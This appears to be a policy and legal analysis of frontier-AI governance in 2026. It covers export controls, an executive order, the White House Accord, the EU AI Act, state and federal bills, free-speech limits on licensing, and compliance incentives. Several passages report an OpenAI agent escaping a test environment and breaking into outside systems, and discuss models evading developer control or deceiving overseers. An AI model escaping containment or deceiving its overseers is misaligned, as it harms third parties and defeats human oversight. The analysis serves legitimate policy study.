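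Commerce's access-based reading of "export" was probably wrong, but even a court that thought so might have let the letter stand if it found that no specific prohibition forbade it. Legion could also have challenged the letter under the First Amendment, though courts have not settled how far it protects a model's answers or a customer's right to receive them. Developers can't safely assume that a court will reject a weak legal theory, or reject it soon enough to matter.

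### Executive Order 14409

The export letter arrived ten days after the president had chosen a much gentler approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary review. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May because he feared it would slow American companies down, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

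The review starts with classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it. A developer may ask whether a model it is building will qualify. It may then give the government access for up to thirty days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

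The developer can decline at every step. If government testers find something alarming, the order gives them no power to delay the release. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify on that ground. The thirty days count back from a planned release, so a developer can use a model internally indefinitely without reaching that stage.

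The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the export letter a stark contradiction of that sentence. As a legal objection, this is weaker than it sounds, because the sentence means that the order itself creates no such power, not that officials may not use powers they already have. Another clause expressly leaves existing agency authority intact. The contradiction is one of policy, since companies had heard on 2 June that review would be voluntary, and on 12 June one of them needed a licence to serve its foreign customers.

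Participation may also be less optional than the order's wording implies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order as a step in the right direction, but worried that giving the NSA director so much discretion would let officials use the process against a company they were fighting, such as Anthropic.

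Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy makes sense, since published hacking tests would help both attackers and any developer that wanted to train a model to pass them. But officials could publish the basic procedure without describing any tests. The five senators had asked about this procedure, including how a company learns of a concern, how it can answer with its own evidence and to whom it can appeal.

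### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump published a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, with room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

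The Accord is broader than Executive Order 14409, but the companies run most of the checks themselves. Monitoring and audits can cover how a company trains and uses its models internally, which a review before release largely misses.

A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and set the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has done what it promised, but they do not determine how much an auditor may examine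 or who reads the results. An auditor whom the developer hires and can replace has some reason to be lenient, as a commercial review board does when drug companies pay for its work.

The Accord offers no obvious remedy if a signatory doesn't hire an auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor calling the agreement "nonbinding", and the reported terms include no fine. A promise made to the president for nothing in return is not normally an enforceable contract. The Accord is harder to enforce than a grant condition, because an agency can withhold money when a grant condition is broken.

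Other laws could apply to what a company says about its compliance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. If a developer falsely advertised that independent auditors had checked its models, the commission would have a plausible case, though a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, not a fine. Companies that sell shares to the public can also owe damages if they mislead investors about something important. That matters to Google, Meta and Nvidia, and to Anthropic, which is preparing its first public offering. Neither law would force a company to hire an auditor, and a developer that openly announced it was leaving the Accord would not have deceived anyone.

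Agencies could make parts of the Accord binding by writing them into contracts, and a company that falsely certified compliance could then face a False Claims Act case. So far the pressure to comply is mostly informal. A company that withdrew would disappoint an administration that buys AI, chooses trusted partners and can send export letters. The recombinant DNA companies of the 1980s had similar reasons to follow voluntary rules, but those rules became easier to follow over time. Safety work on AI models may become more expensive as the models improve, which would give signatories a growing reason to skimp on it.

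### The charge of de facto licensing

On 26 June, the day Commerce sent Anthropic its second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had asked for this after previewing the model's capabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

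The Center for American Progress argues that these steps add up to a licensing system without a statute, in which the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The center accepts that the risks from Mythos may have justified the export letter, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. But it objects to secret decisions by an administration that has used other powers against companies it dislikes. Under secret rules, it says, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other.

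The administration describes the same events as cooperation. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House wrote when Trump signed the June order, arguing that such oversight would chill speech and innovation. Sacks describes the export letter as a reluctant last resort against a company that would not fix a dangerous fault. OpenAI called its own limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis 2026) offers partial outside support for this account, allowing that the letter may have answered a legitimate cybersecurity concern but also that it could have been misguided or disproportionate.

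The charge is legally wrong for every developer except Anthropic, and it was right for Anthropic only during those eighteen days. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any licensing rule. But the charge is much closer to the truth about how companies now have to think. After the July hearing, a company would be rash to still treat the process in the June order as optional. Representative Ami Bera asked there whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that his bureau could restrict a model's distribution if they ignored the process.

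However, the evidence for a settled system is thin, consisting mainly of one letter, one delayed release and one official's remark, all from the same few weeks. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have held back or approved later models in the same way. The House members had also asked whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, so the restriction looks more like a response to one company than the start of a general scheme.

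If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes a licence useful. A British embryo researcher knows the legal criteria in advance and can rely on the licence once the authority grants it, whereas a developer that submits a model under Executive Order 14409 gets no public standard to design for and no promise that Commerce won't send a letter the following week. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that officials also lack a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies. A limit on one risky function might have dealt with the jailbreak with far less disruption. The five senators feared that customers would adopt Chinese models to protect themselves from sudden shutdowns. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June letter, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the letter caused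 the rise.

Anthropic has not objected to the idea of a government veto. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, provided the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The threat of an export letter also works best against a company that serves foreign customers from its own computers and can cut off their access. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them, and the export regulations generally exempt published software. A developer that lets only its American employees use a new model exports nothing under any of these theories, however dangerous its research with the model is.

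## Statutes written for frontier AI

A statute written for frontier AI could bind even a developer that gives only its own American staff access to a new model. Whether it does depends largely on whether its requirements begin when training starts, when the company uses the model itself, or when it releases the model to customers.

Early proposals were strict. In 2023 a framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, written with Senator Josh Hawley, called for licences for sophisticated general-purpose models, which developers could hold only if they managed risks, tested models before deployment and reported incidents. A year later, California's legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down. According to the committee report *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), the bill would also have barred them from releasing or using a model that posed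 an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Legislators then turned to lighter duties, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around safety frameworks that developers write and publish themselves.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whoever financed the model. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American laws. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

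The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to train or release the model.

The Commission's powers apply afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, examining a model directly and requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access.

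### Whether Europe's research exemptions cover internal testing

Article 2 of the Act contains two research exemptions. One covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The other covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company is using for research or prototyping before release.

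An incident in July 2026 showed what these clauses might exclude. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test.

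According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act. Their case is strong for an unreleased prototype, since Article 2 explicitly exempts testing before release, but much weaker for a model already on sale.

The Commission could answer that developers must assess systemic risks arising from a model's "development", a word that would add little if everything before release were exempt. A company could reply that the word covers continued development of a model it has already released. The Commission could also note that Article 2 does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which doesn't describe a test that the company meant to keep in a sealed environment. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission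 was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may settle some of these questions. Even if the exemption applies, it does not excuse a developer from other European laws, including those against hacking.

The Act also may not cover some models that companies use only internally. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding text, suggests that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that used a new model only to speed up its own research could rely on that passage. A model that had no connection to the European market would be outside the Act altogether.

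### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

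When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Starting a training run is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the run needs no review, and the company writes its own account of internal use. SB 53 does not let any California official delay a release. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). That protection matters because outsiders have few other ways to learn about unreleased models.

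SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's July break-in apparently hurt nobody, so it would not have been reportable on that ground. It might have been reportable on another ground if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates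 an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with an enacted law on frontier safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Federal legislators have already borrowed heavily from the law.

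### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with four more cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text keeps California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and divides developers by size (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

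| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Register; publish a framework; hire an annual auditor; report on internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All of these, plus continuous review by a licensed assessor |

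The duty to register comes closest to a training trigger. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and paid a fee. This is weaker than a licensing requirement because the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. The provision gives officials no ground to reject a complete statement over the dangers of the planned model.

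The July bill is stricter about internal use than California's law. Developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model themselves, as well as whether to release it. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would have access to staff, records and systems, and would report at least every six months on the risks from both released models and those in internal use. It would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a judgement similar to the one the P3CO group made about pathogen experiments.

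Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the assessor had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives the assessor a reason to be strict, which the auditors under the White House Accord may lack. An annual auditor has a narrower job under the bill, which is mainly to check whether a large developer follows its own framework. A company could comply with a weak framework and still run a dangerous project.

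A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The OpenAI break-in would therefore probably have been reportable. Each violation of these reporting and transparency duties could cost up to $1 million. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that the penalty would accrue daily.

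The size thresholds can exempt a well-financed company that sells nothing, because it may spend billions on training and still have less than $50 million in revenue. Unless it belongs to a larger group, it would not have to publish a framework, hire an auditor or report on internal use. California's revenue threshold has the same effect. These tests work partly as release triggers, because a company usually needs customers before it has revenue. The July text also lets Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power and money but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Commerce could not extend the rules to cover them.

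### The December bills

Trahan has since published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

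Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), published in September, had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. Monitors inside a company can see work long before release, but the approval requirement is tied to release, so a developer that kept a model for its own staff would not need approval under it.

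The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published the text on 2 December, two weeks after an outline. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them internally or externally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violators would face civil penalties and that emergency powers would apply to models posing "a serious and immediate danger".

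SAFE would also regulate the research that produces the next model. According to Hashim and colleagues, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop new models. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid AI research done entirely by AI systems. Limits on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to enforce because officials can count chips and hours. Limits on capabilities would require an agreed measure of progress, which is hard to define because a model may improve greatly at hacking but barely at chemistry.

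A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Its sponsors were responding to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development.

Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, but its emergency powers would begin almost at once. If the president signed it in January 2027, companies would not face routine tests until about July 2028. The July FRONTIER Act would have been no faster for very large developers. Commerce would have had 180 days to write the rules for assessors, and those developers would have had another year after Commerce licensed the first assessor able to take on a client.

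None of these bills is close to passing. Any that Congress has not enacted when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Anthropic's draft and the power to block a model

Companies have also written legislation. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft, under which evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

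Government lawyers could block a model's release or use only by persuading a court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Because the power covers use as well as release, it could apply to an unreleased model.

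The word "imminent" would narrow this power the most. Suppose testers found that an internal model could design a dangerous virus, but no one outside the company had access to it and no employee seemed likely to misuse it. The government would struggle to show that deaths were imminent, although it might reasonably want better security before anyone used the model again. A regulator applying SAFE's standards could act on the capability alone.

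*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The June export letter partly supports that argument, since Commerce needed no court order to send it. But a slower power with a clear legal basis may be more useful to officials than a fast one that a judge might strike down. The draft is also narrower than the government veto that Dario Amodei endorsed in June, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had promoted since that month.

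Other legislators have focused first on the government's power to intervene. In July, after the OpenAI incident, House members proposed authority to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft reported in September would have combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a general obligation to avoid causing foreseeable harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These powers help only if officials learn of the danger in time, which depends on testing and reporting before release.

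### Training, internal use or release

Suppose a very large developer starts training a model in January, gives it to its own engineers in May and sells it from November. California would learn about this internal use from a summary the company wrote, probably by August, and the public would get a report in November. The MONITOR Act would require approval by November, after six months of internal use. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have to test the model before May, and any limits on inputs would already apply in January.

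| Law or bill | Event with the strongest duty | Who evaluates the risk | Can officials stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the EU market | The developer, with Commission checks | Yes, on the EU market |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Release | The developer | No |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Independent organisations | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use or release | Government evaluators | Yes |
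| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation | Registered evaluators | Only through a court |

Release is the easiest event to police because a company cannot sell a model secretly. A rule limited to release also leaves researchers free to experiment, and many of their projects will never reach the public. Such a rule makes sense for some dangers, because a model that could help someone make a weapon, for example, does most of its harm once outsiders can use it.

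Other dangers arise before a model is released. OpenAI's prototype broke into outside systems during a test. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a company can use a powerful model to build its successor before any regulator has seen either. A rule that applied only at release would be like checking a new virus only when the laboratory wanted to share it. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

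An internal-use trigger needs a careful definition, because developers run unfinished versions of a model throughout training. Requiring evaluators to clear each version before anyone tried it would stop ordinary work, but counting only a company-wide launch would let a hundred engineers use the model for months before review. A workable rule might allow a small test team early access in a sealed environment, and require outside tests before the model could write the company's code, connect to the internet or run experiments. The sealed environment would itself need inspection, because OpenAI's incident began in a test environment.

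Training is easier to detect than internal use because a run above 10²⁶ operations requires many chips. But no one knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. P3CO's reviewers had a similar problem with experiments, though they had a proposal that named the virus and the planned changes. Requiring a licence for every large run would therefore either burden the developers of many harmless models or depend on guesses. Duties that don't depend on predicting capabilities, such as protecting the weights and agreeing when to pause for tests, are better suited to the start of training.

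These laws apply mainly to a few rich companies. Their computing and revenue thresholds mostly exclude universities, which are the main institutions that grant conditions reach. New York's original bill also expressly exempted academic research at accredited colleges. Excluding universities is sensible while only companies can afford the largest models, but a university that obtained enough computing power could train one under few of these duties.

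### When federal law would shrink the states' reach

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Obernolte and Trahan published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* explains that the draft spared state laws on activities at or after a model's deployment. States would still have lost much of their power over training and internal use. Unless federal rules covered those stages equally well, the draft would have moved the trigger for regulation towards release.

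Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override made it harmful on balance. The sponsors narrowed the override before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July, and a release published by Capitol Releases quotes Bullock calling that version the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Anthropic's draft would override some stronger state laws, which none of the three December proposals would do.

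### Licensing software and the First Amendment

If software is speech, a law that requires a company to get a licence before publishing an AI model looks like a prior restraint, which is a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. No pathogen law has had to overcome this objection.

The best-known case concerns encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him he needed a licence to publish its source code abroad, including on the internet, because the government treated strong encryption as a weapon. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) an appeals court panel ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians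 use equations. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no meaningful court review.

*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the judges ruled. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code, which people can read, and left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, deserves the same protection. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument, so they look more like object code. But researchers study published weights, and a company that releases them also shares a scientific result.

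Later courts recognised code as speech but allowed more regulation of what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected but treated the government's interest in controlling its function as a separate matter. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The program expressed ideas, but the order targeted its ability to unlock discs. A government could use the same distinction to defend a law that restricts a model because it can break into a power company's network.

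Courts have said little about whether the First Amendment protects AI models themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. The trial judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question. Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic concerned the company's own public statements, which are plainly speech, and did not decide whether Claude's answers or weights are speech.

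Even a duty to publish can raise the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, because the requirement forced companies to give opinions on controversial speech. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These subjects are closer to product safety, which makes the law easier to defend, but a developer could still object to having to publish its judgement of its own risks.

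### Whether training a model is speech or conduct

Opponents of licensing research can also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating information, as well as spreading it, is speech. Training a model creates information in a sense. In *The New Censorship* (2004), the law professor Philip Hamburger similarly argued that institutional review boards for research on people amount to unconstitutional licensing, because scholars need their permission to ask questions and publish the answers. Courts have not accepted his argument broadly enough to end the review system, and much of the research it concerns consists of talking to people.

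The government replies that it may license dangerous conduct even when its purpose is to learn something. A microbiologist needs a certificate to possess plague bacteria, even if she grows them to discover and publish facts. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card and held that the government may regulate conduct with an expressive side if the regulation serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than necessary. Running thousands of chips for months and letting a model operate a company's computers are both conduct in the ordinary sense.

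This reply is strongest for internal use. When an unreleased model writes code or runs experiments, the company isn't addressing an audience, so a rule requiring tests first would restrict publication only indirectly. The reply is weakest when a company wants to publish its model's weights, because the regulator would be deciding whether the public may receive them. A duty that starts before release may therefore be easier to defend than one that starts with release, and it would also cover more of the research. SAFE's bounds on capability growth are harder to classify. The draft would regulate inputs and methods, like a rule on restricted pathogen experiments, but critics could fairly call a limit on capabilities a limit on what researchers may find out.

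A court would probably strike down a licence to publish that depended on the "ideological neutrality" federal buyers now demand, because such a licence would regulate opinions. Tests for hacking ability or for escape from human control, by contrast, do not favour one political view over another.

Procedure may decide a close case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short fixed time, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. For permit systems that do not regulate content, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) requires less, mainly clear standards and access to a court. A licensing law could meet either standard if Congress included technical criteria, a deadline after which the developer may proceed, and a quick appeal. Anthropic's draft, in which the government must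 first persuade a judge, comes closest to *Freedman*. An approval system that let officials delay without limit would have the same faults that the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules.

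## What a developer stands to lose under each instrument

A licensing law can survive a constitutional challenge and still not change a company's behaviour if the penalty is small or officials rarely detect violations. Grant and procurement conditions have a further weakness, because the company can turn down the money. A simple model shows how much the government has to offer or threaten in each case.

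### Two decisions, and how a statute removes one

Let V be the benefit a party gets from a grant or contract, and c what it loses by complying with the conditions, including through delays and abandoned projects. The party accepts only if V is greater than c.

A developer bound by a condition still has to decide whether to comply. Let g be the gain from breaking the condition, p the chance that officials detect and prove the breach, and L the total resulting loss, including repayments, penalties and future business. The developer complies only if p × L is greater than g, which means p must exceed g / L.

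A party that expects nobody to check its compliance can accept funding and ignore the condition attached to it, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that a condition works.

Under a statute, the company has no funding offer to decline, so V no longer matters. It can comply, stop the activity or move it abroad. It can also break the law, in which case the comparison between p × L and g still applies.

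### A university with $220 million at stake

Suppose a university spends $400 million a year on research and gets $220 million of it from the federal government (55%, the average share). Suppose the July 2026 pathogen policy costs it $2 million a year in staff time and delays. The university has to spend the federal money on the funded projects, so the benefit to the university, V, is less than $220 million. But even if it valued each federal dollar at ten cents, V would be $22 million, eleven times the cost of complying.

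A university that accepts a funding condition may still not comply with it. Suppose skipping the review of one risky project would save the university $1 million. If the only consequence were a fraud case over a $2 million grant, it might lose about $6.1 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 16% to deter it. If officials instead barred it from $120 million a year in life-science funding for five years, it would lose $600 million, and a chance of about 0.2% would be enough.

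The policy's deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on whether officials would use the ban. They debarred EcoHealth Alliance, but a five-year ban on a large university would also end hundreds of harmless projects, and administrators may doubt that any agency would impose one. The model also treats the university as one person. In practice the investigator gets the publication and the university bears most of the loss, which is a good reason for the policy to let agencies hold employers responsible.

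### A contract worth 0.15% of a quarter's revenue

Anthropic's agreement with the Department of War had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. If the department had spent all of it evenly, the company would have received $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of its $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The full two-year ceiling equals about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue.

The share was larger when the two sides signed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so $25 million would have been 1.8% of it. The growth rates Nolan reports imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the company refused the department's term. The same $25 million would have been about 0.5% of that. A buyer whose spending stays level quickly loses bargaining power over a company growing this fast.

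Revenue also overstates V, because serving the customer costs money. At Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 15%, $25 million in sales would yield less than $4 million in profit. Considering the contract alone, the company should therefore refuse any term that costs it more than about $4 million a quarter.

### When other customers leave too

This calculation understates the pressure on Anthropic, because the department canceled the agreement and also barred its other contractors from using Claude on their work for the department. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, describes how the exclusion could spread to the whole federal government. The department sits on the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that manages supply-chain risks, and one department's designation could start a process that leads to that wider exclusion.

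The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated in a March court statement that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from defence work alone. Across the whole business, he put the figure at "multiple billions", after allowing for how cautiously each customer might read the government's orders. He also warned of damage to investors' confidence and said the harm would be "almost impossible to reverse".

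According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract reacted by replacing Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some needed to rebuild products containing work done with Claude.

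To include this threat in the model, let E be the profit a company would lose through exclusion and q the chance that refusing a term leads to it. The company accepts if V + q × E is greater than c. If a term cost Anthropic $100 million a year and the agreement brought in about $15 million a year in profit, at a 15% margin, Anthropic would refuse without a threat of exclusion. If exclusion would cost it $3 billion in sales, or $450 million in profit at the same margin, it should accept once it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 19%. The true loss could be larger, because a company that suddenly loses sales still has to pay for computing it has already reserved.

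Anthropic refused even though Hegseth had told it what would follow. It may have thought he was bluffing or that a court would stop him. But complying would also have meant a loss that is hard to measure in money, because the company regarded the two restrictions as essential to the purpose for which its founders created it. Refusing may even have brought in business.

That possibility influenced the D.C. Circuit's order of 8 April. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won, but they found the amount unclear. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected, and had told staff that the company's app had risen to second in the App Store. The judges described Anthropic's interests as mainly financial and gave more weight to the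 military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a conflict.

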